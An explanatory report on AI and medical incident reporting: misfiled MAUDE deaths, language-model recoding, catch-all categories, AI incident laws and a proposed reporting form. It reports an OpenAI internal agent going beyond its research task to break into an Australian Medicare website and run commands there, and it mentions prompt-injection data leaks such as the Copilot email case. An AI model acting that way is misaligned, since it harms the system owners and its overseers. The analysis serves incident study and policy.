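*Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports* (2021) used software to search reports from the end of 1991 to April 2020 for terms such as "patient expired". The search found 290,141 reports, of which reporters had filed 151,145 as deaths and 138,996 under another heading or none. Researchers read a random 1,000 of those not filed as deaths and found that the patient had died in 23%. This suggests that about 31,552 reports described a death but were not filed as deaths.

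Those reports make up 17% of all the deaths in the sample (31,552 out of 31,552 + 151,145). This is the share of deaths that reporters misfiled, and it is easy to confuse with the 23%. The trade publication MedTech Dive began its story by saying that 23% of the 1,000 reports had a label other than death, when all 1,000 did. Neither percentage describes MAUDE as a whole.

Some of these reports may have been correct. A patient with a heart pump may die of something unrelated to the pump, and the FDA told MedTech Dive that reviewers must consider the whole report and any later additions. The FDA and the researchers also disagree about how the filing category affects review. The researchers wrote that the agency routinely reviews every report filed as a death but not every injury or malfunction report, while the FDA said it reviews them all. MAUDE was receiving about 150,000 reports a month by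 2021, according to Madris Kinard, a co-author whose company made the search software, so the agency probably didn't read every report closely.

The researchers looked only for deaths that reporters had missed, so they could not find events wrongly filed as deaths. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) checked for both kinds of error. It used OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 to recode 1,841 reports about AI devices without showing the model the original codes. The model's event type differed from the manufacturer's in 119 reports (6.5%), six of which involved a death.

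The manufacturer had filed one of the six cases as an injury. A suspected stroke patient who could not speak had vomited and stopped breathing inside an MRI scanner, where the equipment around her head and the position of the camera hid her distress. All four human reviewers agreed that this was a death. The manufacturers had filed the other five cases as deaths, and the reviewers unanimously agreed with the model's classification of three of these as malfunctions. Six cases are too few to show which mistake is more common.

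Li and colleagues also had the model choose from 487 codes for what went wrong with the device. Human reviewers compared a sample of its choices with the manufacturers' without knowing which was which. When they had a preference, they chose the model's code 74% of the time, compared with 88% for event type.

But these reviewers could judge only which code fitted the text better. For example, manufacturers of an ultrasound system often chose "poor quality image", while the model assigned "defective component" because some narratives mentioned only a faulty probe. The manufacturer may have known about the poor image but not described it. If so, replacing its code with the model's would have removed that fact from the database.

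### When the narrative does not say

It is usually harder to tell from a narrative whether AI contributed to an event than whether somebody died. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Handley, Krevat and colleagues read 429 MAUDE reports about devices that use AI. They judged that 108 (25.2%) were potentially related to the AI and 148 (34.5%) contained too little information to tell. The share related to AI could therefore be anywhere from 25% to 60%.

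Here, reading the narratives left more than a third of the cases unsettled. Some of the reports that Li and colleagues used contained almost no text. The narratives averaged about 120 words, but the shortest had only four. Babic and colleagues found that the structured fields in AI device reports are often empty too, so a coder cannot count on them to supply the missing information.

Other kinds of report can be more informative. *Automated classification of primary care patient safety incident report content and severity* (Evans, Anastasiou and colleagues, 2020) used 31,333 reports from general practice and similar services in England and Wales. Trained clinicians had already read and coded the reports, putting 3,392 (10.8%) under "insufficient detail" and only 501 (1.6%) under "other". Using two separate labels is a good way to record the result of recoding, because it distinguishes reports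 that need a new category from those that need more facts.

### From word counts to language models

Having clinicians read every report is too expensive. Staff in England and Wales were filing more than 100,000 reports a month when Evans and colleagues at Cardiff University tested whether software could code them.

Their best program scored the words and short phrases in each narrative, giving more weight to those that appeared in few other reports. It then learned which scores went with each of the clinicians' categories. With more than 30 categories available, it chose the same category as the clinicians for 52.6% of reports. It correctly identified 72.8% of the reports in which a patient had died.

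The program had particular trouble recognising reports with insufficient detail. Evans and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, which is the chance that the program ranks a random report from a category above a random report from outside it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The program scored 0.791 for "insufficient detail" despite having 3,392 examples, and 0.973 for lost medication with only 40. Reports of lost medication probably use similar words, whereas vague reports may have only their missing details in common.

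Language models can follow written definitions, so they do not need thousands of coded examples. This was an important advantage for Krifors, Beskow and colleagues (2026) in *Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model*, because more than 500 people had classified the incident reports in their Swedish region, often inconsistently. A model given examples of these classifications agreed with human coders only about half the time. It did much better with instructions based on how experienced pharmacists make such decisions. A classifier trained on reporters' past choices may therefore learn to overuse "other" as they did.

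*A Large Language Model-Based Approach for Coding Information from Free-Text* (Rango, Lorenzoni and colleagues, 2025) tested the simpler task of finding where patients fell in Italian hospitals and whether they were hurt.

| Study | What the program decided | Reports | Agreement with human coders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues (no language model) | Type of incident, 11 broad categories | 31,333 | 64.1% |
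| Evans and colleagues (no language model) | Type of incident, detailed list | 31,333 | 52.6% |
| Krifors and colleagues | Whether it was a medication error | 200 | 96.0% |
| Krifors and colleagues | Kind of medication error | 200 | 76.5% |
| Rango and colleagues | Whether the patient fell in their room | 187 | 94.7% |
| Rango and colleagues | Whether the fall caused an injury | 93 | 97.8% |

Both old and new programs did worse with finer categories, which are usually what a vague report needs. Some of the high scores also make the programs look better than they are. Krifors and colleagues describe all 200 of their test reports as medication error reports, so a program that always answered "yes" might have scored well too. Rango and colleagues tried several model settings on a single set of reports and chose the best. They also left out every report that did not mention the fact they were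 looking for, so they did not test what the model does when a fact is missing.

### How well do models classify AI incidents?

The AI Incident Database began publishing automatic classifications in 2025. In Mylius's tool, described in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025), a language model first summarises an incident, lists the harms and chooses categories. In a second request, the model rates how severe the harms were, using only the list of harms because commentary in the original news stories had led to mistakes. The tool also rates its confidence according to whether the reports contained enough information, and saves a short reason for each decision.

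Mylius's spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. Some ratings were further off, and he traced some of those to thin or inconsistent reports.

This tool became MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which now covers 1,600 incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test of eight models against two experts on ten incidents. The experts classified the incidents separately, then agreed on a final answer for each. On severity, cause and broad type of risk, several models matched that answer at least as often as the experts had first agreed with each other.

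That is a low bar for severity, because the two experts agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (a weighted kappa of 0.31, which gives credit for near misses). The comparison also favours the models a little, because they had to match a considered joint answer, while each expert had to match the other's first attempt.

The models did worst at assigning the risk levels in the EU's AI Act. Four of the eight models agreed with the experts less often than chance would predict. After the researchers clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the experts' level on all five classifications. But they wrote and tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents, so the model may do less well on others. They plan a larger study with some incidents held back for testing.

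In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), a model identified which work tasks were involved in 286 incidents. It agreed well with two researchers (a kappa of 0.76), but this was below the reference level the researchers had set. Its main error was choosing tasks that sounded plausible but belonged to a different industry.

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) used a model to extract from 9,705 news articles how companies and others had responded to each incident. A second model checked 375 of the resulting statements against the articles and rated 86.7% faithful. Most of the unfaithful ones described the right action but omitted the article's hedging or the source of the claim. This is a serious problem for incident databases, which often record allegations. A coder who sees only the extracted statement may record a company's promise as something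 it has done.

The same project also created a catch-all category by accident. The model was supposed to write "No mitigation taken" both when an article mentioned no response and when the article was not about an AI incident. A reader could also take the label to mean that the company did nothing. About 2,800 articles received it. The second model judged all 26 of these labels in its sample to be correct, but a reader still can't tell which meaning applies to a given article.

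Software can sometimes recover a missing fact by finding another report of the same incident. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) developed a program that matches new reports to incidents already in the AI Incident Database. Their data had 3,805 reports about 815 incidents, an average of almost five per incident, so a detail missing from one report may well be in another.

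### Do models guess when the text is silent?

Older and smaller models often give an answer when the information they need is missing. In *When Confidence Fails* (2026), researchers gave models medical questions for which the right answer was "insufficient information". The best of them, GPT-4o, chose it only 38.2% of the time. *Scaling Open-Weight Large Language Models for Hydropower Regulatory Information Extraction* (2025) found that models extracting facts from regulatory documents tended to supply a plausible value when the document lacked one.

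Han, Young and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant test, *PSEBench*. They wrote realistic but artificial hospital reports and had 15 models decide whether Minnesota law required the hospital to report each event to the state. In 1,362 cases, they removed a fact the decision depended on, but the model could ask a simulated records system for it before answering. In another 257 cases, the report included all the facts but the law was unclear, so the right answer was "uncertain".

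| Model | Never asked, although a fact was missing | Answered "uncertain" when the law was unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% | 65.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.0% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.0% | 66.5% |
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 7.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.1% | 6.2% |
| MedGemma (27B) | 99.7% | 0.0% |

The best models usually detected that information was missing, but MedGemma, which has extra medical training, almost never did. The difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 shows that models are quickly getting better at expressing uncertainty, but even GPT-5.5 gave a definite answer in a third of the unclear cases. Nearly all of its wrong answers in those cases were "reportable". A model that made the same mistake when recoding AI incidents would inflate the count for whichever category it treated as the safe choice.

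Overall accuracy can hide these guesses. *ExtractBench* (2026) therefore counts leaving out a fact that is in the text separately from inventing one that is not. Inventing a fact creates false precision and is probably worse for an incident database, because an invented cause looks just like a real one. Anyone testing a classifier should include reports that lack the answer and check how often the classifier leaves the field empty.

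Krifors and colleagues tried to identify doubtful cases by having the model classify each report three times, with a critical review after each attempt, giving six answers in total. They suggest accepting a result of 6–0 or 5–1 and sending closer votes to a person. This should catch ambiguous reports, but a guess would still be accepted if the model repeated it every time.

Sometimes "not stated" is the right code, and it should be treated as a finding about the available evidence. Mengesha and colleagues treat missing estimates this way in their method for estimating trends in AI harm. They give no estimate if experts' plausible range for a figure spans more than a factor of 100, and they count that as a finding about the state of the evidence.

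### Correcting the totals

A classifier that makes mistakes can still produce good statistics if experts check a random sample of its work. Li and colleagues recommend a method called prediction-powered inference, which in its simplest form is:

corrected share = model's share in all reports + (experts' share in the sample − model's share in the sample)

Suppose a model classifies 12% of 5,000 reports marked "other" as voice-cloning scams. Experts then review a random sample of 200 of the 5,000 reports. The model labeled 26 of those 200 as scams (13%), while the experts labeled 20 (10%). The model is overcounting by about three percentage points, so the corrected share is 12% − 3% = 9%.

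The experts could have estimated the share from their 200 reports alone, but if the model is mostly right, including its results for the other 4,800 makes the estimate more precise. The method corrects the overall estimate without showing which individual labels are wrong. It also treats the experts' answers as correct, so it cannot recover facts missing from the narratives.

People should do the checking if possible. When Li and colleagues had models judge the 119 disagreements over event type, GPT-4.1 chose its own code over the manufacturer's in 86% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by a different company, chose GPT-4.1's code in 67%.

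### Checking "other" before the report goes in

A vague answer is easier to correct while the reporter is still available. *Data Validation Other Text Excerpts* describes a check used by the Oregon Patient Safety Commission (OPSC), which collects reports from the state's health facilities. If somebody selects "other" and types an explanation, an alert prompts the reviewer to consider whether an existing option would fit. The reviewer can then change the answer or click to confirm that "other" was correct.

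The commission's reason is that the typed text "frequently describes an existing category". The commission does not say how often, or whether the alert has reduced the number of "other" answers. The Chicago prescription audit found that prescribers did the same thing.

One advantage of the Oregon check over a compulsory category is that reporters can keep "other" for a truly new kind of event. However, a busy reporter can dismiss the alert with one click. An expert could reclassify a sample of the confirmed "other" answers, which would show how often that happens.

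Such an alert can also help when the reporter knows more than they wrote, if it prompts them for the missing fact. It is much less useful months later, when the reporter may have left or forgotten.

### Auditing against the original records

An outside auditor can look at the records behind a report. Hospitals have long experience with such audits. Coders turn each patient's notes into diagnosis and procedure codes, and an auditor can check those codes against the notes.

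*Systematic review of discharge coding accuracy* (Burns, Rigby and colleagues, 2012) covered 32 British studies that checked hospital codes against patients' notes or specialist registries. In the comparisons with notes, the median accuracy was 83.2%, so about one code in six was wrong. Accuracy ranged from 50.5% in the worst study to 97.8% in the best.

Median accuracy for the main diagnosis rose from 73.8% to 96.0% after 2002, when England began paying hospitals according to the treatment they recorded. Payment gave hospitals a reason to code carefully and gave the government a reason to check. The review cannot separate these effects, and the earlier and later studies did not cover the same hospitals. The improvement is still more reassuring than the growth in well-paid codes under American Medicare, because accuracy was measured against patients' notes.

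For AI incidents, the developer's logs, records of which model version was running, and messages between staff would serve the same purpose as patients' notes. An auditor with access to these could recover much of what a company knew but did not report. But a hospital has to keep notes to treat its patients, and an AI company may have no similar reason to keep a user's conversation. Without rules about what to keep, the important records may be gone by the time of an audit.

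### The penalties on Cruise

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise staff had seen the dragging on video, but the company's early reports to NHTSA left it out.

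Three authorities penalised the company for what it had failed to disclose:

| Authority | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 |

The last was a criminal fine. Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, and prosecutors agreed to defer the case. NHTSA also required a plan for better reporting and put the company under closer supervision for at least two years.

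Cruise's fines come to about $2.1 million, very little for a business on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Losing its driverless permits did far more damage. California suspended them three weeks after the crash, partly because the Department of Motor Vehicles believed Cruise had misrepresented safety information. A regulator that can stop a company from operating probably has more influence over its reports than one that can only fine it.

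No measure of vague answers would have caught this omission. Cruise could have entered the date, the place, the pedestrian and the injury correctly, marked no field "other" or "unknown", and still left out what its car did after the first impact. A coder who reread the report would have found nothing wrong with it. The authorities could prove the omission because the car had recorded the crash on video and they were able to see it.

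## How should an AI incident form and database be built?

AI incident laws set precise deadlines but require little detail about what happened. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. A report of a "critical safety incident" must cover four things:

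- the date
- the reasons the incident qualifies
- a "short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it involved internal use of the model

A company could meet these requirements in two sentences without naming the model version, the cause or the safeguards in place. If it learns more later, it may amend the report but does not have to. The list appears to be a minimum, so the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, could probably add questions without a new law.

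The reasons for qualifying are less specific than they look. One of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident is harm from a "catastrophic risk". This covers help with a chemical or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or theft that a model carried out without human supervision, and a model evading its developer's control, if more than 50 people are killed or seriously injured or the damage exceeds $1 billion. A report that gave only this reason wouldn't show whether the incident involved a chemical weapon or a theft.

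Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a portal where developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially. Cal OES must review developers' reports but need not review the public's. It may share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the public cannot obtain them through records requests. The public will see only an anonymised annual summary, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first as due on 1 January 2027.

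### Where other rules and templates invite vague answers

New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition of a critical safety incident, according to Sidhu and colleagues. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026).

The EU AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. The European Commission has published a reporting template for the most powerful general-purpose models and a draft template for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The OECD has a voluntary framework of 29 reporting criteria. Researchers at CSET have proposed components for a mandatory scheme that would also cover near misses.

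| Rule or template | Status and deadline | Where a vague answer can get in |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force. 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A "short and plain statement" is enough |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027. 72 hours | The definition of an incident is as broad as California's |
| European Commission templates | Duties phased in. 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Open questions, such as "What is the likely cause?" |
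| OECD's 29 criteria | Voluntary | Broad causes, such as "human error" |
| CSET's components | Proposal | A company could attach general documents about the model and say little about the event |

Sidhu and colleagues compare the Commission, OECD and CSET approaches in detail, treating the two Commission templates together. Even dates can be ambiguous. The Commission asks for an end date but does not define it, so one company might enter the day it fixed the system and another the day the harm stopped.

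The Commission asks for details about the AI system, such as a serial number and software version. These suit a packaged product better than an AI agent, whose behaviour also depends on its instructions and the tools it can use. The OECD's criteria include how independently the system was acting and whether several systems were involved. CSET's components include documents such as model cards, which describe a model's design and testing.

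The Commission sensibly leaves the definitive causes of an incident to a final report. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions with little guidance may produce uninformative answers. The OECD offers categories instead, including overreliance, intentional misuse and human error, but "human error" could mean a user's typing mistake or an engineer's decision to switch off a safeguard.

The Commission's questions about who was affected focus on users. Someone who loses money to a caller with a cloned voice is not a user of the cloning software, so the most important victim might appear only in the narrative.

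### A template to build on

Sidhu and colleagues propose a template that fixes several of these problems. Reporters mark each report as initial, follow-up or final, and an identifier links reports on the same incident. Reporters describe what the system did separately from the suspected causes, and they mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. They can list more than one AI system and choose more than one type of harm.

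The template's lists would still produce many "other" answers. The options for a system's intended use include facial recognition and hiring, but not research or coding by an agent. None of the listed types of harm clearly fits a break-in to a computer system that exposes no personal data. The form does not define two of the causes, "model issue" and "system issue", which could cover almost any failure. The model's name and version appear to be required from everyone, including members of the public who have no way of knowing them.

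### The proposed form

The form below keeps the best parts of that template but has shorter lists and a separate field for how the incident was discovered.

| Field | First-level options |
|---|---|
| What happened | False or harmful content; wrong decision about a person; unauthorised access or change to a computer system; physical event; service failure; other event |
| The AI system's role | Acted without a person approving the step; advised a person who then acted; served as a tool for someone doing harm; was the target of an attack; held harmful material without creating it; other role |
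| Suspected cause | Training or design; instructions, tools or information; mistake in carrying out the task; missing or failed safeguard; human decision; other cause |
| Harm | Death or injury; psychological harm; loss of money or property; loss of privacy; discrimination or other rights violation; security breach or disruption; environmental damage; other harm; none found |
| How it came to light | Automated monitoring; staff review; user or victim; outside researcher; journalist; public authority; other |

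Reporters could choose several options in every field except the first, and each option would have a one-sentence definition. For example, "acted without a person approving the step" would mean that the system took the action that led to the harm and nobody had agreed to that action beforehand.

With separate fields, as on a death certificate, one vague answer doesn't spoil the whole report. Separate fields would also have prevented much of the confusion at the CyberTipline. Amazon could have chosen "held harmful material without creating it", and a company whose user had made abuse images could have chosen "served as a tool for someone doing harm".

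The form should show detailed options only after the reporter picks a broad category. Long lists with overlapping categories confuse hospital staff, but analysts lose information if the form has only broad ones. For example, a reporter who picks "unauthorised access" could then choose between reading data, changing data, running commands and "other". Picking "other" as the broad category should also open follow-up questions.

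The list of causes adapts a framework from *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), which sorts causes into system factors, such as training data; contextual factors, such as the tools an agent can use; and "cognitive errors" in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. Suppose an agent obeys instructions hidden in a web page and sends a user's private data to a stranger. A weak input filter is a system factor, the malicious page is a contextual factor, and the agent may also have made a cognitive error by mistaking the page's text for a request from its user. Each cause calls for a different repair, so reporters should be able to choose more than one.

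Outsiders often cannot identify the agent's error. After researchers showed that a malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data, outsiders could not tell from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the email's hidden commands for its user's requests or had told them apart and complied anyway. Investigators would need the activity logs and the model's written reasoning, though Ezell and colleagues caution that this reasoning does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

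The field for how an incident came to light helps analysts spot false trends. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of failures. If a company improves its monitors, it will record more incidents even if its systems fail no more often.

The form includes "None found" so that people can report near misses. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If AI incidents are similar, a scheme restricted to serious harm will miss most of the warnings.

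The rules on what to report need equally careful wording. Wei and Heim describe American data breach laws that exempted encrypted data. Companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed the loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

### Recording what nobody knows

Every answer would carry one of these labels:

- known
- estimated
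- not known yet
- cannot be known
- withheld

For the first two, the reporter would also state the basis, such as a system log or a witness. Reporters would use "other" only for facts they know but cannot fit into a category.

An answer of "not known yet" should come with a deadline for the reporter to update it. If the reporter still doesn't know by then, the answer should change to "cannot be known", with a reason. Otherwise the field could stay unfinished forever, as an unknown road surface can in NHTSA's crash data.

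Only developers would have to supply the version, the safeguards and the suspected cause. Many users will not contact a government. Wei and Heim cite a European poll in which consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time and a government agency only 10% of the time. AI companies therefore need their own reporting channels and should be required to pass serious cases on.

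A shared identifier would link reports of the same incident from different people, so that their information can be combined. In American records of aircraft hitting wildlife, for example, Air Traffic Organization staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that had also come from other sources.

Ezell and colleagues propose that a company report the exact model and system version, the agent's tools and what those tools allowed it to do, and a redacted activity log. The company would keep the full logs, records of changes to the system, and details of each tool's state before and after the incident, in case an investigator needs them.

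### What the database should keep and publish

The database should keep the original narrative and the reporter's original categories, even if a coder later changes the categories. Each time a category is assigned, it should also record the date, the name or type of coder, and the version of the taxonomy. Analysts can then undo mistakes, or find out whether "other" became rarer because reports improved or because a language model recoded them.

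The operator should publish the share of catch-all answers for every field and, where confidentiality allows, for every reporter. It should count "other", "not known yet", "cannot be known", "withheld" and blank answers separately. A developer that often reports the model version as unknown, when similar companies rarely do, probably keeps poor records or is avoiding the question. Companies may start guessing to improve their published figures, so the operator also needs to audit a sample of specific answers.

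California could not easily publish figures for named companies, because the law requires an anonymised, aggregated annual summary. Readers might identify companies even without names, because so few train frontier models. But the state could publish the overall share for each field, starting with the first summary.

### Changing the categories without breaking the trend

Categories need revising as AI changes. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a taxonomy from before transformers, which would now put most incidents under "other". A database can review its categories often but change them only on fixed dates, so that different years are easier to compare.

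An editor could read serious "other" reports as they arrive and the rest once a quarter, or a random sample of the rest if there are too many. The editor would look for reports that share a mechanism and call for a similar response. Five such reports might be enough for a provisional second-level category, or one if the harm was severe. The threshold should be a number of reports, not a percentage, so that a rare new failure can reach it. Five is a judgement, and an operator should adjust it if too many provisional categories prove useless.

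Before adding a category permanently, the operator should have several people sort the same reports independently. If they can't tell the new category from an old one, the new one needs a better definition or should stay part of the old one. The operator could release a new version of the taxonomy once a year, with a table that maps each old code to its replacement.

The mapping is simple if a category has only changed its name or merged with another. A split is harder, because the old code does not show which new category a report belongs in. Suppose 400 old reports are filed under "other", and the new version adds a category for agents that break into computer systems. An editor rereads a random 100 of them and finds that 15 belong in the new category. The best estimate for all 400 is 60, with a 95% range of roughly 35 to 85. A chart should show this estimate for the earlier period, because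 a zero would make it seem that the problem began when the category was added.

For the same reason, coders should classify a sample of new reports under both the old and new versions for a few months after each change. The database can also host several taxonomies. Sidhu and colleagues argue that conflicting legal definitions cause difficulties, but that having several taxonomies can be useful because each helps answer different questions.

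### The Medicare breach on two forms

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

OpenAI had assigned the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare site. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September.

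California's law probably did not require a report. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, the damage was apparently far below $1 billion, and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI. If OpenAI had answered California's questions anyway, it could have given the date, confirmed that the incident involved internal use, and added a statement such as "A model accessed files on a government website during a research task." These answers would be true, but they would omit that the agent had run commands on the server without permission and that it had tried another agency first.

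The proposed form would hold much more, even with only public facts:

| Field | Entry | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 19 June 2026, about 4–5am | Known |
| What happened | Unauthorised access: ran commands on the server, read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, created a test file | Known |
| AI system's role | Acted without a person approving the step | Estimated |
| Model and version | Unknown | Not public |
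| Tools and permissions | Unknown | Not public |
| Safeguards | Lacked those typical of public models | Known |
| Cause: the website | A flaw let outsiders run commands without a password | Known |
| Cause: the agent | Unknown why it went beyond its task | Not public |
| Harm | Security breach; no sign of access to personal information | Estimated |
| Other systems affected | Unknown | Not known yet |
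| How it came to light | Staff review of past agent runs | Known |
| When the affected organisation was told | 10 September 2026 | Known |

("Not public" is a label for outsiders. OpenAI would have to answer or use one of the standard labels.)

Four of the 12 fields are unknown, a catch-all share of 33%. OpenAI should know the model and its tools, and its logs may help explain why the agent went beyond its task. If a confidential report to a regulator still lacked those three answers, the regulator would know what to request.

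The harm is "estimated" because it rests on an absence of evidence. *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the exposure involved aggregate data and file names but no patient records. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage". Both statements are reassuring, but either could change.

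The word "accessed" can also leave out part of what happened. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, writes that the agent accessed public and non-public files. According to OpenAI's email, the agent also created a small test file, which means it changed the server's contents. The second-level options for unauthorised access would record both the file access and the change.

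Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems were potentially compromised. Each should have its own linked report, as should the failed attempt on the health institute, which may be a near miss. A single entry would count as one incident when there may have been several.

Separate date fields are also useful because they show where delays occurred. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports Albanese's complaint that OpenAI took too long to reveal the breach. Of the 83 days between the breach and OpenAI's email to Services Australia, up to 54 passed before OpenAI documented the breach internally, and 29 passed after that. Better monitoring might have shortened the first period, and a 15-day deadline for telling the victim would have roughly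 halved the second.

The review could find a breach from June only because OpenAI still had the records. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic's default in 2025 was to keep inputs and outputs for 30 days. A limit that short might have erased the evidence before anyone looked, which is a good reason to keep agents' logs longer.

The breach also shows how a broad label can delay a response. OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability" by email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email was sent. OpenAI did explain in the email that a model had exploited the flaw, but staff had to open it to learn this. A report coded "unauthorised access" and "acted without a person approving the step" might have gone straight to a senior official.

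### Would the form ask too much?

A long form can discourage voluntary reporters and overwhelm a small regulator. Duplicate requirements add to the work. Wei and Heim note that 22 American federal agencies have at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements, some of which overlap. They describe a better arrangement at the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of oil spills, railway accidents and other emergencies at a single contact point and forwards them to the right agency.

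An AI scheme could do the same and keep the first report short. A member of the public would answer the questions about the event, the harm and the product, and write a narrative. Developers could have software fill in the version, tools and settings. Only serious or novel incidents would need a full analysis of causes. This would still be more work than California requires, and nobody has measured how long the proposed form would take to complete.

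Legal risk is harder to deal with, because companies may write less in their reports if they expect victims' lawyers to read them. California's law does not mention the use of incident reports in court. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery.

Protection does not guarantee cooperation, however. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined an American scheme for confidential reports of near misses, which was modelled on aviation's. Fear of punishment also deters candid reports, which is one reason few schemes achieve both learning and accountability.

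One compromise is to separate the facts from the analysis. The regulator would receive the facts, such as what the system did, which version was running and who was harmed, and could punish false statements or omissions. A body without enforcement powers would receive the company's analysis of the causes, filed under the same incident identifier, and courts could not use that analysis as evidence. A company might move embarrassing facts into the protected analysis, so the law would have to state that a fact gets no protection merely because it also appears there.

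Trade secrets are a weaker reason for leaving fields blank. A regulator can receive the model version and safeguards without publishing them, and the company can keep its most sensitive records unless an investigator needs them. California already lets frontier developers remove trade secrets from other documents they must publish, such as their safety frameworks. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Applying this rule to incident reports would let readers tell withheld answers from missing ones.

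### Is it too early for a standard?

Nobody knows what the main kinds of AI failure will be in five years, and a list of them written into law could be hard to change. OpenAI has said that AI developers lack a clear standard for reporting misalignment, which is model behaviour that conflicts with what the model's developers or users intend.

But waiting causes problems too. In Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI says it did not separately disclose its agents' activity on a wiki because it considered this misalignment similar to examples it had already shared. SiliconANGLE contrasts this with an incident that OpenAI handled as a security matter and disclosed the next day. The label "misalignment" was broad enough to make a new event look like an old one, and the choice of label affected whether the public heard about it.

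OpenAI has since published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme launched in September 2026 with six reports. But if every developer writes its own scheme, each can decide what counts as a new kind of incident, and their totals will not be comparable.

The form and database should standardise the information that is hardest to recover later. The law could set the basic questions, the labels for uncertainty, the identifiers, and the duty to keep narratives and logs. A regulator could revise the categories every year, because coders can use the narratives to reclassify old reports.
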